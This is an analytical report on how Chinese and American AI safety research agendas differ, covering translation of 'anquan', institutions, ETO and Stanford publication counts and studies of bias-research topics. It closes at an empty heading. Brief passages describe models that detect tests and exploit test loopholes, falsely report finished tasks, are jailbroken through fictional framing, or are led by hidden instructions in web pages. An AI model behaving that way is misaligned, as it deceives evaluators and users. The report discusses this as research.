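# How the national makeup of research communities shapes AI safety agendas

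## What is being compared, and in which words

AI safety is research and practice aimed at keeping artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing harm. Universities, companies, nonprofits and government institutes in many countries work on it, but not all on the same problems. A research agenda is the set of problems a community works on and the share of effort each receives. Agendas can vary from country to country with what governments require, who funds the work, and how researchers believe the technology will develop. Commentators disagree about how far the Chinese and American agendas differ, partly because of the words they use.

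### The basic terms

The International AI Safety Report comes closest to providing a common vocabulary. An independent team writes this review of the science with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, including China and the European Union. The 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI system as safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or malfunction. It uses "security" more narrowly, for resilience to technical interference such as cyberattacks or leaks of a model's source code. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact, which the 2026 edition leaves out to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems. A count of safety papers based on the 2025 scope would therefore be larger than one based on the 2026 scope.

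Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making a system pursue what its developers or users intend. Whose intentions count is not fully settled. Bengio and colleagues allow for those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, and a government may claim to speak for society. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Loss of control is when AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily correct or stop them. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. Some researchers think loss of control could cause such an outcome, while others regard the prospect as a distraction from harms that AI already causes.

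Testing is one example of a safety problem. Before releasing a model, a developer usually checks whether it will do dangerous things, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test can pass and still be dangerous after release. Laboratories in Shanghai and San Francisco face the same problem, though one researcher might classify it as alignment and another as evaluation.

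### Who belongs to which community

A national research community consists of the researchers who work at institutions in one country, whatever their citizenship or birthplace. A computer scientist who grew up in Chengdu and works for an American AI company belongs to the American community, and the papers they write there count as American.

Andrew Yao's career shows the rule applied in the other direction. Yao, perhaps the most respected computer scientist in China, was born there and spent thirty years at American universities, where his research won him a Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) recounts his move to Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2004. Classified by employer, his work was American before the move and has been Chinese since, whereas classifying it by birthplace would make all of it Chinese.

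This report assigns researchers to countries by employer because employers and their governments set many of the conditions of research. A company that wants to launch a chatbot in China must satisfy the Chinese regulator whatever passports its engineers hold. But this rule leaves out the training and habits that people carry with them when they move. It is also harder to apply when researchers write together across borders. In 2023 Yao and the Tsinghua policy scholar Xue Lan wrote a paper on managing extreme AI risks with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both work in Canada, so the paper belongs to at least two national communities.

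### Topics, framings and government positions

Comparisons between countries often conflate what researchers study, how they describe it, and what their government says. Two countries can differ on one of these but not the others.

Fabricated video shows how the same topic can be framed in different ways. Bengio and colleagues discuss AI-generated content as a tool for scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery, and treat the manipulation of opinion as a further risk. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's Minister of State Security, discussed the same technology as a matter of political security. Chen warned that a convincing fake of a senior leader could spread quickly and trigger unrest, according to the summary by Lee (2026) in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*. The same detector for fake video could serve either concern, although the first is about people deceived by fraudsters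 and the second is about public order under the Party.

Government positions can differ from both. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower development of frontier models and tighter controls on chip exports to China. China's foreign ministry dismissed the essay as "fearmongering". Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, found scepticism in much of the Chinese technical and policy community, but not outright rejection. Many of the sceptics doubted Amodei's motives, and others doubted that a slowdown was feasible. Some influential policy advisers told Sheehan and Zhuang of growing worry about frontier risks and of interest in slowing down as one response. These private conversations cannot show how common that view is, but they show that the foreign ministry was not speaking for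 everyone.

Americans were also divided. While several heads of AI companies asked for a slowdown, President Donald Trump denounced efforts to constrain AI as a "sick conspiracy", as Lee notes. Someone following only the two governments that month would have seen little sign that anyone in either country wanted to slow down.

### One Chinese word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety (protection from accidents) and security (protection from hostile acts), so a translator into English has to choose between them. Sheehan explains that in Chinese writing on AI, the word is used for catastrophic risks, the cybersecurity of models, and content security, which means preventing a model from producing text or images that the law or the authorities forbid.

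One line from China's 2017 national plan for AI development reads very differently depending on whether it is translated with "security" or "safety". In the published English translation, a heading calls for an AI *security* supervision and evaluation system. A Chinese-speaking reader who retranslated the passage, in a discussion of *China's Plan to Lead in AI* on the web forum LessWrong, wrote "Establish an AI safety supervision and evaluation system", and complained that the published version used "security" every time without regard to context. "Security" suggests work for an intelligence service, while "safety" suggests something closer to product testing. The passage under the heading supports both readings. It begins with the effects of AI on national security and the protection of secrets, then covers employment, social ethics, privacy and methods for testing AI systems.

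Context sometimes settles, or nearly settles, whether *anquan* means "safety" or "security". In July 2024 the leaders of the Chinese Communist Party issued the decision of their Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy. The decision's official English version includes a call to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The Chinese clause uses *anquan*, so a translator working from it alone could have written "security". Sheehan relied on the clause's position in the document. It is in a section on national security, but in a part that deals with disaster relief, food and drug safety and biological hazards, and the decision mentions AI-generated content elsewhere. He concluded that the leaders had in mind large-scale threats to public safety, comparable to industrial disasters or epidemics. This is a sensible inference, though later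 commentary did not fully confirm it. An official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, while an article in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, discussed the dangers of large models and called for research into frontier safety technology.

The English titles of translated Chinese documents are a poor guide to their subject. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a translation of a draft national standard, deals mainly with content the Communist Party finds objectionable, from pornography to criticism of its monopoly on power. By contrast, the white paper in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) is titled "AI Security" and introduces its subject with Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Both words can even appear in the same translated document. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* lists "agent safety" and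 "AI security capability maturity assessment" among the 2026 priorities of TC260, the Chinese standards committee for cybersecurity. A search of translated documents for "AI safety" will therefore pick up some censorship rules and miss some discussions of machines escaping control.

Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI in the newsletter ChinAI, writes "safety/security" rather than choosing one word, as does Sheehan where the sense is unclear. English usage is changing too. The United Kingdom founded an AI Safety Institute in 2023 and now calls it the AI Security Institute. The official Chinese term "controllable" (可控) is also ambiguous. It can refer to human oversight, state authority or independence from foreign suppliers.

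### The institutions on each side

The list of contributors to the International AI Safety Report gives a fair picture of the Western side. The writers who work with Bengio and colleagues come from universities such as Berkeley, MIT and Oxford, and from nonprofits such as Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which build frontier models and run their own safety research, reviewed the text. The British AI safety institute helped run the secretariat. AI safety institutes are government-backed bodies that test advanced models or support research on their risks.

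In China, universities and state laboratories have played a larger part. Sheehan found that leading universities produced much of the technical work up to 2024, while the main AI companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI (now Z.AI), published relatively little. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese bodies that do the work of a safety institute, lists two government-backed laboratories, Shanghai AI Lab and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, along with TC260 and a policy institute at Tsinghua. China has since gained a self-described counterpart to the foreign institutes, CnAISDA, whose leading figures include Yao, Xue and the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety group, works outside the laboratories. Its delegation briefed OpenAI's technical staff in San Francisco in October, according to *Chinese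 AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* (Maxwell, 2026).

Regulators are also more closely involved. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content and public AI services, guided the writing of the national AI safety framework, according to a separate study by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), and two bodies under the CAC released it. Scientists and security officials sometimes serve in the same group. Concordia AI describes a working group led by Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, with vice-chairs from the national computer emergency centre and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. At its first meeting, Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks. It is hard to say whether such a group belongs to the research community or to the state.

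### Two opposed readings

In December 2024, 17 Chinese technology companies signed a pledge on what its English text called "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw the pledge as evidence of a "surprising consensus" between leading Chinese and American developers on the need for safeguards. Alex Colville of the China Media Project read it as a Party-led initiative that puts political security first. Colville points out that ten of the signatories contributed to a national standard that places violations of "core socialist values" at the top of its list of risks.

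Colville's argument is part of a wider view that the two communities pursue different goals under the same name. Lee says that Americans argue about safety versus speed and the Chinese about control versus speed, where control means the Party's command over information, data and social order. Lee grants that some researchers in China study frontier risks, but thinks they have far less institutional weight than the security and industrial ministries. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, which draws on interviews around the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, similarly describes Chinese frontier laboratories that generally treat safety as a matter of compliance, under regulators who still worry mostly about content. A July 2026 study cited in Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) also found that political requirements are increasingly embedded in technical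 standards for generative AI.

The opposing view is that Chinese and Western researchers increasingly study the same risks. Sheehan argued this early, describing how concern about catastrophic risk spread from a few elite scientists around 2020 to the Party leadership in 2024. More recent events have strengthened that case. According to a column in Jewish World Review, Concordia AI's annual report for 2026 finds that Chinese concern has shifted from what AI systems can say to what they can do, and that papers on frontier safety have multiplied. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reports that by September the CAC itself was warning about loss of control and the misuse of AI in biology. Inferential Gap (2026) credits Z.AI with two of the most significant frontier safety moves by any Chinese developer, both in the summer of 2026.

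Those who see different goals rely mostly on regulations and the companies that must obey them, while those who see convergence rely more on scientific papers and the statements of senior scientists. Both could be right about the part they look at. Signatures on international documents are weak evidence for either view. Sheehan himself notes that China had other reasons to sign the Bletchley Declaration, the 2023 statement on frontier risks, such as keeping a seat in international talks. A shared list of priorities, such as Singapore AISI's *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), records what its contributors think deserves effort, which may not be where the effort goes. Some evidence fits both views. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of advanced AI but ranked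 it a medium-to-low priority for governance.

The readings make different predictions about research. If the goals differ, Chinese safety papers and company tests should concentrate on forbidden content and cover loss of control only briefly, regardless of what officials sign abroad. If the agendas are converging, the mix of problems in Chinese papers should resemble the American mix, and more closely each year.

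## How much safety research each country publishes

Between 2019 and 2024, American institutions published more AI safety research than those of any other country, and Chinese institutions came second, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project of the Georgetown University research centre CSET. ETO's figures also show Chinese output growing much faster than American output. But safety made up a far smaller share of China's AI research than of America's, at least in the earlier years for which ETO published both figures. The reliability of these findings depends on how ETO counts.

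### How ETO counts safety papers

ETO found no accepted definition of AI safety research, so it wrote its own with CSET's analysts. The definition covers research focused on making AI systems do their intended job in real-world use, with few harmful side effects. This includes work on alignment, monitoring and controlling AI systems, explainability, removing unwanted bias, and robustness (the ability to cope with unusual or malicious inputs). A paper on why a car's camera misreads a defaced road sign counts the same as one on whether a language model deceives its users. ETO leaves out most privacy research, along with research agendas and theoretical arguments about what fairness requires. Public policy papers are less likely to qualify, even when they discuss safety.

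In defining safety research, ETO assumes that developers who have not stated a system's purpose do not intend it to do anything illegal or widely condemned. For example, it assumes that the designers of a credit-scoring program do not want it to discriminate unlawfully. By the same reasoning, a paper on keeping a chatbot within China's content rules could count as safety research, which matters for comparisons with China.

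ETO trained a classifier, a program that sorts articles automatically, to identify AI safety research. CSET staff first marked a sample of articles as safety research or not. ETO then wrote simple rules to predict those judgements, many of them using keywords, and kept the rules whose labels were correct at least 74% of the time. It used these rules to label a larger set of articles, trained the classifier on that set, and ran it on all the English-language AI articles in its database. ETO warns that the classifier sometimes includes papers that are not about safety, and calls its numbers estimates.

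ETO credits a country with a paper if at least one author works at an institution there. A paper by nine researchers in Beijing and one in Boston therefore adds one to both the Chinese and American totals. The usual alternative is fractional counting, which would give China nine-tenths of that paper and the United States one-tenth. Hung (2025), in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, applied fractional counting to AI papers of every kind and found that China produced nearly 36% of them in 2025. Because the counting methods differ, ETO's shares are not comparable with Hung's.

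### The figures for 2019 to 2024

The table gives ETO's latest figures for eight of the ten largest producers. "Top-cited" articles are the 10% of each year's safety articles with the most citations. The last column shows the share of each country's articles that are top-cited.

| Country | Safety articles | Growth, 2019–2024 | Citations per article | Top-cited articles | Top-cited share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
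| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 48.1 | 1,643 | 13.9% |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 35.5 | 916 | 13.5% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 32.3 | 264 | 10.2% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 37.8 | 313 | 12.7% |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 13.0 | 100 | 4.3% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 137% | 39.8 | 209 | 14.1% |
| Australia | 1,186 | 177% | 50.9 | 230 | 19.4% |
| Italy | 1,047 | 176% | 25.5 | 100 | 9.6% |

China's annual output had come close to that of the United States by the end of the period, which the six-year totals do not show. If each country's output grew at a steady rate, the United States published about 1,500 articles in 2019 and 2,500 in 2024, while China published about 460 and 2,100. India went from about 65 articles to about 1,000, passing both Germany and the United Kingdom. These estimates are rough, since output does not grow so evenly.

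Citations roughly show how much other researchers use the work. The average American article has about a third more citations than the average Chinese one, but the share of articles that are top-cited is almost the same in both countries. Age probably explains part of the difference. Articles collect citations over time, and more of China's are recent because its output grew so quickly. The top-cited measure avoids this problem because it compares only articles from the same year. The United States also has more of the very famous papers. Its top-cited articles average 235 citations, against 172 for China's.

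India's articles are the newest of all, which lowers their average citation count. But only 4.3% reach the top-cited group even when compared with articles of the same age, so age does not explain India's position. India's influence has not yet kept up with the rapid growth in the number of articles it publishes.

Some smaller countries have a higher share of top-cited articles than either of the two leaders. Almost a fifth of Australia's articles are top-cited. Singapore is not among the ten largest producers, yet it has 165 top-cited articles, far more than India. Joint papers may explain some of this, because a small country gets full credit for a widely cited paper even if most of its authors work elsewhere.

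### Safety as a share of each country's AI research

Countries that publish a lot of AI research usually publish a fair amount on safety too. The specialization ratio adjusts for this by dividing a country's share of the world's AI safety papers by its share of all AI papers. A ratio of 1 means the country publishes as much on safety as its overall output would suggest, and a ratio below 1 means it publishes less.

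To compare a country's share of AI safety articles with its share of all AI articles, both figures have to come from the same edition of the data. ETO published a matching pair for 2017 to 2022. *The state of global AI safety research* reports that 40% of safety articles had American authors and 12% had Chinese authors. For AI research as a whole, *The state of global AI research* gives 18% for the United States and 25% for China. The ratio is 40 ÷ 18, or about 2.2, for the United States and 12 ÷ 25, or about 0.5, for China.

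| Region, 2017–2022 | Share of safety articles | Share of all AI articles | Specialization ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 40% | 18% | 2.2 |
| Europe | 19% | 17% | 1.1 |
| China | 12% | 25% | 0.5 |
| United States, top-cited only | 58% | 36% | 1.6 |
| Europe, top-cited only | 15% | 19% | 0.8 |
| China, top-cited only | 20% | 31% | 0.6 |

ETO's rounded totals, about 30,000 safety articles out of 1.2 million AI articles, imply that roughly one American AI article in 18 was about safety, compared with one Chinese AI article in 83. The American share was more than four and a half times the Chinese share overall, but two and a half times among top-cited articles.

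Missing Chinese-language papers do not necessarily undermine this result, because they lower China's share of all AI papers as well as its share of safety papers. The ratio of these shares is misleading only if safety papers are more or less likely than other AI papers to appear solely in Chinese. They might well be more likely, since work written for Chinese regulators has little need for an English abstract, but ETO's data cannot show whether they are.

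### Why the American share seems to have collapsed

ETO's successive editions suggest a steep decline in the American share of safety articles. That share was 40% for 2017 to 2022, 30% for 2018 to 2023 (in *Still a drop in the bucket*), and 21% for 2019 to 2024. China's share was 12% in all three.

This shift seems to come at least partly from a change in method. Each edition drops one year and adds another, so five of the six years stay the same, and one new year should not usually move a share by nine or ten percentage points. The totals are clearer evidence. In the 2018–2023 edition, 30% of about 45,000 articles is roughly 13,500 American articles. The next edition replaced 2018 with 2024, a year in which American institutions published more, so the American total should have risen, but it fell to 11,829.

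Changes to the database explain at least part of the drop. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions more accurate data on authors' institutions and an expanded classification of research fields. Either change could move articles into or out of a country's total. Many articles also have no usable country data. In the latest edition, the shares of the ten largest producers total only 57%, even though joint papers count more than once. The rest come from smaller countries or from authors whose location ETO does not know, and the published figures do not separate the two.

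Growth rates within a single edition are safer to compare because the same method applies to every year. They show a real change in the two countries' relative positions. Chinese output more than quadrupled between 2019 and 2024, while American output grew by two-thirds.

The revisions also cast doubt on the American specialization ratio of 2.2. Recalculating it requires the American share of all AI papers in the newest edition. ETO's update does not give that share, but it does give shares for two other AI topics. American institutions contributed to 21% of articles on AI in medicine, the same as their share of safety articles, and to 18% of those on autonomy, a topic that includes self-driving vehicles. Compared with those two fields, safety no longer looks like a strong American speciality. The update better supports China's low ratio. Chinese institutions contributed to 15% of the medical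 articles and 19% of those on autonomy, but only 12% of those on safety.

### Papers at the leading conferences

A second count, in Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026*, extends one year further. It covers papers on responsible AI at six major conferences, four on AI in general and two, AIES and FAccT, on the ethics and social effects of AI. Stanford HAI, a Stanford University institute, finds the papers by keyword and groups them under security and safety, fairness and bias, transparency and explainability, and privacy and data governance. The scope is similar to ETO's but also includes privacy.

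The United States published the most safety papers in 2024, with 788 to China's 322, but China overtook it in 2025, with 812 to 394. Singapore followed with 112, the United Kingdom with 103 and Hong Kong, which the index lists separately from mainland China, with 98. The United States still has the largest total for 2019 to 2025.

The American count halved in a year when the total number of responsible AI papers rose by 19%. Stanford HAI calls the reversal sharp but consistent with China's lead in AI publishing generally. But that lead is several years old, so it does not explain why the change was so sudden. A change in how the index assigns papers to countries could produce a swing this large, as the revisions to ETO's data suggest.

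ETO's growth rates make a Chinese lead in 2025 plausible, but not a lead of two to one. If the steady rates estimated above had continued for another year, China would have published about 2,900 safety articles in 2025 and the United States about 2,800. The two countries probably now publish similar amounts of broadly defined safety research. Another year of conference figures would show whether China has really moved far ahead.

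### Chinese papers on frontier safety

Broad counts are a poor measure of research on the most capable models. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety group, keeps a narrower count for China. Its May 2024 report, *The State of AI Safety in China*, covers papers and preprints (papers posted before peer review) to which Chinese authors contributed substantially. The papers had to study frontier models, which for Concordia AI meant mainly large general-purpose models and AI models for scientific research. Concordia AI excluded military weapons and most work on security, such as protecting a model's data from theft. It also left out many safety papers on smaller models to keep the dataset's boundaries clear.

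Under those rules, Chinese researchers produced an average of 6 papers a month for seven months from April 2023, then nearly 15 a month, or about 180 a year, for the following six. ETO counts an average of more than 1,100 Chinese safety articles a year, and probably nearer 2,000 for 2024. Frontier safety was therefore a small part, perhaps a tenth, of what ETO counts as Chinese safety research at that time.

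Output has since grown. According to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), Concordia AI's 2026 edition, released on 14 July, counted about 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, an increase of nearly 60% in ten months. This is the more reliable comparison because both numbers come from one report.

Comparisons with 2024 are riskier because EconoTimes does not describe the inclusion rules for the 2026 count, so the rise from 15 to 57 may combine real growth with a change in what Concordia AI includes. The earlier figure is also a six-month average, while the later ones are for single months, which can be unusually busy or quiet. Concordia AI has changed its rules before. Although it believed interest in safety was growing, its list of key research groups shrank from 13 in October 2023 to 11 in spring 2024, mainly because it had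 raised the minimum to three frontier safety papers in a year. By 2026 the list had 28 groups, most of them at universities.

Even if the counting rules stayed the same, some of the growth might reflect a change in research tools. AI researchers now commonly use large language models, and ETO found that the number of papers on them grew by 886% worldwide between 2019 and 2024. If a researcher switches from testing the robustness of small image classifiers to running similar tests on a large language model, Concordia AI starts counting their work. The new work may matter more for frontier risks, but the researcher may still be studying the same safety problem.

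Concordia AI's figures also have no American equivalent, so they cannot show whether China is catching up. American output may have grown just as quickly. The figures do show that Chinese work on frontier safety is growing, which supports the view that the two communities' agendas are converging.

### What publication counts leave out

ETO's database does not include papers published only in Chinese, so it understates Chinese output by an unknown amount. Other omissions probably affect the United States and the United Kingdom more, because researchers there publish some of their alignment work on LessWrong, similar forums or company websites, which a database of academic articles may miss.

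Company research is especially hard to count, because firms can keep their results private. Hung attributes part of the decline in the American share of AI papers to researchers leaving universities for technology companies, whose work is less likely to reach academic databases. The companies that publish the most safety papers are also not necessarily those with the most influence over frontier models. ETO's list of the top ten includes Robert Bosch, a German maker of car parts and appliances, with 93 papers, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. It includes the Chinese companies Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, but not DeepSeek.

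Paper and citation counts do not measure quality directly. Tsinghua University has more top-cited safety papers than any other institution, 145 to Carnegie Mellon's 126, but Carnegie Mellon's have more than twice as many citations on average. A paper can be cited often because its topic is popular or its dataset is widely used, as well as because its results made AI systems safer. In 2024, Concordia AI instead looked at the records of the scientists leading the main Chinese groups. In 8 of the 11 groups, at least one of these scientists had been nominated for a best-paper award at a major conference or ranked among the most cited 2% of researchers in their field. Concordia AI acknowledged that these measures are incomplete and lag behind current work. They also count earlier achievements, many of which may have had nothing to do with safety.

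## Which safety problems the papers address

The clearest evidence that safety topics differ by country comes from research on bias. Chinese researchers in that field work mostly on language models and recommender systems, while American and British researchers more often develop general methods for measuring and reducing unfairness. The evidence is much weaker for problems specific to advanced models, such as deception or attacks on AI agents. Both Chinese and Western researchers publish on these problems, but nobody has a good measure of how much effort each community devotes to them.

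### The main topics

Much safety research tries to stop people from misusing a model. Work on jailbreak resistance helps models withstand prompts designed to get around their rules, such as a request for bomb-making instructions presented as a scene in a novel. Unlearning removes particular knowledge from a model, such as knowledge about dangerous viruses. Agent security protects AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email and web browsers, from attackers who might hide instructions in web pages the agents read.

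Other work is about whether the model itself can be trusted. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal calculations to learn why it behaves as it does. Tests for deception check whether a model misleads people, for example by reporting that it has finished a task when it has not. Researchers working on superalignment, or scalable oversight, look for ways to supervise systems that are more capable than their overseers.

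Fairness researchers study whether a system treats some groups of people worse than others without good reason. *Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending that overestimates the risk for Black people relative to white people with comparable profiles. Privacy researchers try to keep personal information from leaking out of a model or its training data. Many of these topics have safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for scoring models.

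One paper can cover several topics. A benchmark that measures how often jailbroken models produce racist text concerns both jailbreaks and fairness. Any comparison of countries therefore depends on how its authors sorted the papers.

### Bias research by country

Shrestha and colleagues classified 692 papers on AI bias, published between 2015 and early 2026, by country and topic. They found the papers by searching academic databases and the proceedings of the FAccT conference, then following citations. They assigned each paper by hand to one of five topics according to its main focus.

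The largest topic was general fairness, with 319 papers. It covers definitions and techniques not tied to one application. There were 151 papers on language models and 115 on health care. Another 69 dealt with recommender systems, which choose the products or videos a user sees, and 38 with methods for data arranged as networks, such as links between people.

Shrestha and colleagues counted countries both by all authors and by first author, who usually led the work. First authorship is the better guide to a country's own agenda, because a junior partner in a joint paper may have had little say in the topic. The published figures give each country's share of the papers on each topic. Converting those shares into numbers of papers shows how each country divides its own work among topics.

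| Country of first author | Papers | General fairness | Health care | Language models, recommender systems and networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 337 | 186 (55%) | 52 (15%) | 99 (29%) |
| United Kingdom | 47 | 28 (60%) | 7 (15%) | 12 (26%) |
| China | 51 | 4 (8%) | 5 (10%) | 42 (82%) |

British papers cover almost the same mix of topics as American papers, while the Chinese mix is very different. Of the 51 Chinese papers, 26 are on language models and 12 are on recommender systems. Chinese researchers led about one in six of the papers on bias in language models but only about one in eighty of those on general fairness.

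Shrestha and colleagues also tested whether country and topic are related across 11 countries. They shuffled the data 10,000 times to simulate no relationship, and the shuffled topics were almost never as uneven across countries as the real ones. The relationship was weak to moderate overall, at 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the gap between China and the United States is much larger than that figure suggests.

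Timing may account for some of the gap. Research on language models grew rapidly after 2022, and Chinese safety research has grown especially fast in recent years, so China's papers would lean towards language models even if its researchers had the same interests as Americans. But papers on general fairness also multiplied after 2022, and China still has only four of them. The choice of sources could matter too. As in ETO's data, papers published only in Chinese are probably missing, and including FAccT favours countries whose researchers often publish there.

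The American lead in general fairness could affect research elsewhere. Shrestha and colleagues argue that this work supplies definitions and benchmarks to the rest of the field, and that these may not suit every society. They note that many Western cultures take direct eye contact as a sign of confidence, while in Japan it can seem disrespectful. Software that scored eye contact in job interviews could apply one rule to everyone and still put Japanese applicants at a disadvantage. However, they base this argument mainly on shared vocabulary and citations, and they do not show that Chinese papers on language models use American definitions of fairness.

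### Other comparisons by country

A smaller count covers research on AI governance, the rules and institutions for managing AI. *AI Governance in the Context of the EU AI Act* (2025) sorts papers by the uses of AI that the European Union's AI law singles out. The United States published the most papers, or tied for the most, in eight of the nine categories. China published the most in the other, which the paper links to earlier findings on AI in education.

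The Chinese and American numbers in this count are often close. Each country had 13 papers on systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities and 7 on biometric identification. The United States led by 10 to 7 on managing workers, by 7 to 4 on predictive policing and by 5 to 3 on critical infrastructure. Two or three more papers would erase any of these leads, so they are poor evidence of different priorities. The equal numbers on biometric identification suggest that researchers outside the West also examine surveillance technology, though it is impossible to tell from a count whether Chinese and American researchers ask the same questions about it.

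A far larger study covers language models but was not designed to compare safety topics. In *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits*, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2025) started with 168,331 papers from 77 leading computer science conferences between 2019 and 2024. They used a language model to identify the papers about language models, based on each paper's title and abstract. They then used software to group those 16,193 papers into 50 clusters by the similarity of their abstracts, and another language model to name each cluster.

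Xia and colleagues identified the country of each author's institution and compared the ten most common topics in the United States, China and the United Kingdom. Adapting models efficiently, improving their reasoning and reducing hallucination (producing false statements) were prominent in all three. American papers focused more on applications and prompting, while Chinese papers focused more on models that handle both images and text. British papers most often dealt with embedding, which turns text into numbers that a computer can compare.

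Hallucination is the only topic Xia and colleagues discuss that is close to safety, and researchers may work on it simply to make products more accurate. The study therefore compares research by country but provides little evidence about safety agendas. It shows that Chinese and American researchers share many interests in language models generally, so similar topics in their safety papers would not be surprising. Xia and colleagues suggest that national strengths in applications, such as robotics in the United States, explain the differences between the countries, but they do not test this hypothesis.

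Researchers could use the same method to find out which safety problems each country's papers address. They would need to keep Xia and colleagues' country labels and sort the safety papers into narrower topics. Other studies have sorted safety papers this way but did not record the country.

### Companies, universities and two Western camps

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety research of companies and universities. It covered 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from January 2020 to March 2025, with authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. A language model sorted the papers into eight categories. The study counted joint papers fractionally.

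Companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while universities did most of the work on ethics and bias. Safety and reliability work from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also drew more citations than work from any of the six universities, so counting papers understates how much the companies' priorities influence the field.

Strauss and colleagues are most concerned about what happens after a model reaches the public. They searched the wider set of generative AI papers for words linked to risky uses and effects, including medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched. Universities published a little over twice as many papers as companies overall, but more than six times as many on misinformation, 53 to 8. On persuasion, addiction, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and similar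 behaviour, universities published 16 papers and companies 6.

The percentages are low partly because the search missed relevant papers. To find medical papers, for example, Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", which would miss a paper that mentioned only patients or doctors. The comparison between companies and universities is more reliable, because they used the same search terms for both. Strauss and colleagues blame the companies' choices on commercial incentives and an ideology centred on existential risk. Their paper counts fit that explanation but do not establish it, since companies may also study alignment because they have the models and computing power this requires.

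All six universities are American and the companies are American-owned, so the study does not compare countries, but it does show that topics differ between employers within one country. In China, universities account for 20 of the 28 groups on Concordia AI's 2026 list for frontier safety, according to EconoTimes. Comparing Anthropic's papers with Tsinghua's could therefore make a difference between companies and universities look like one between the United States and China.

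However, the gap in bias research is not explained by whether researchers work at universities or companies. Shrestha and colleagues found that, among the leading institutions, Carnegie Mellon and Cornell led the most papers on general fairness, while Google was more often a partner. If Chinese research resembled that of American universities, it should include plenty of work on general fairness, but Chinese researchers led very little of it. Chinese universities do study bias, and Renmin University was among the leaders on bias in language models.

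Western researchers are also divided between AI safety and AI ethics. Safety researchers, in this narrower sense, tend to worry about systems that deceive people or escape control, while ethics researchers concentrate on discrimination and other present harms. The two groups disagree about whether extinction risk is a distraction, and some safety researchers find the ethics researchers' calls for justice too vague to build into a system.

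In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how often AI safety and ethics researchers work together. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then had a language model remove irrelevant results. Of the 6,442 papers left, 45% used only safety terms, 46% used only ethics terms, and just under 10% used both.

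Among authors with at least two papers, 83% of collaborations were between people in the same camp, either safety or ethics. A chain of five or fewer collaborations connected 17% of pairs made up of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller assigned the camps at random.

Roytburg and Miller also say that contact between the camps depends on a small number of people. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest chains between safety and ethics researchers. But the figure was still 53% when they assigned the camps at random, so most of this dependence comes from how scientists generally collaborate. The camps are separate, but about half of authors with two or more papers had used terms from both fields.

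Roytburg and Miller did not record researchers' countries, so it is unclear whether Chinese researchers are split in the same way. Adding authors' institutions to the data would make it possible to check, because Chinese researchers publish heavily at several of the conferences they chose. The low Chinese share of papers on general fairness suggests that China has a smaller ethics camp, at least in English-language research, but it does not show that Chinese safety researchers spend more of their time on loss of control.

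Keyword counts can also mislead because the same word can refer to different safety problems. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the safety literature, found that "control", "robust", "agent" and "explore" were among its most distinctive terms. The review interprets them as signs of work on safe reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error without causing damage as it learns. A paper that often uses the word "control" may therefore be about keeping a robot from hitting a wall, rather than about machine takeover or state authority.

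### Frontier risks in Chinese and Western papers

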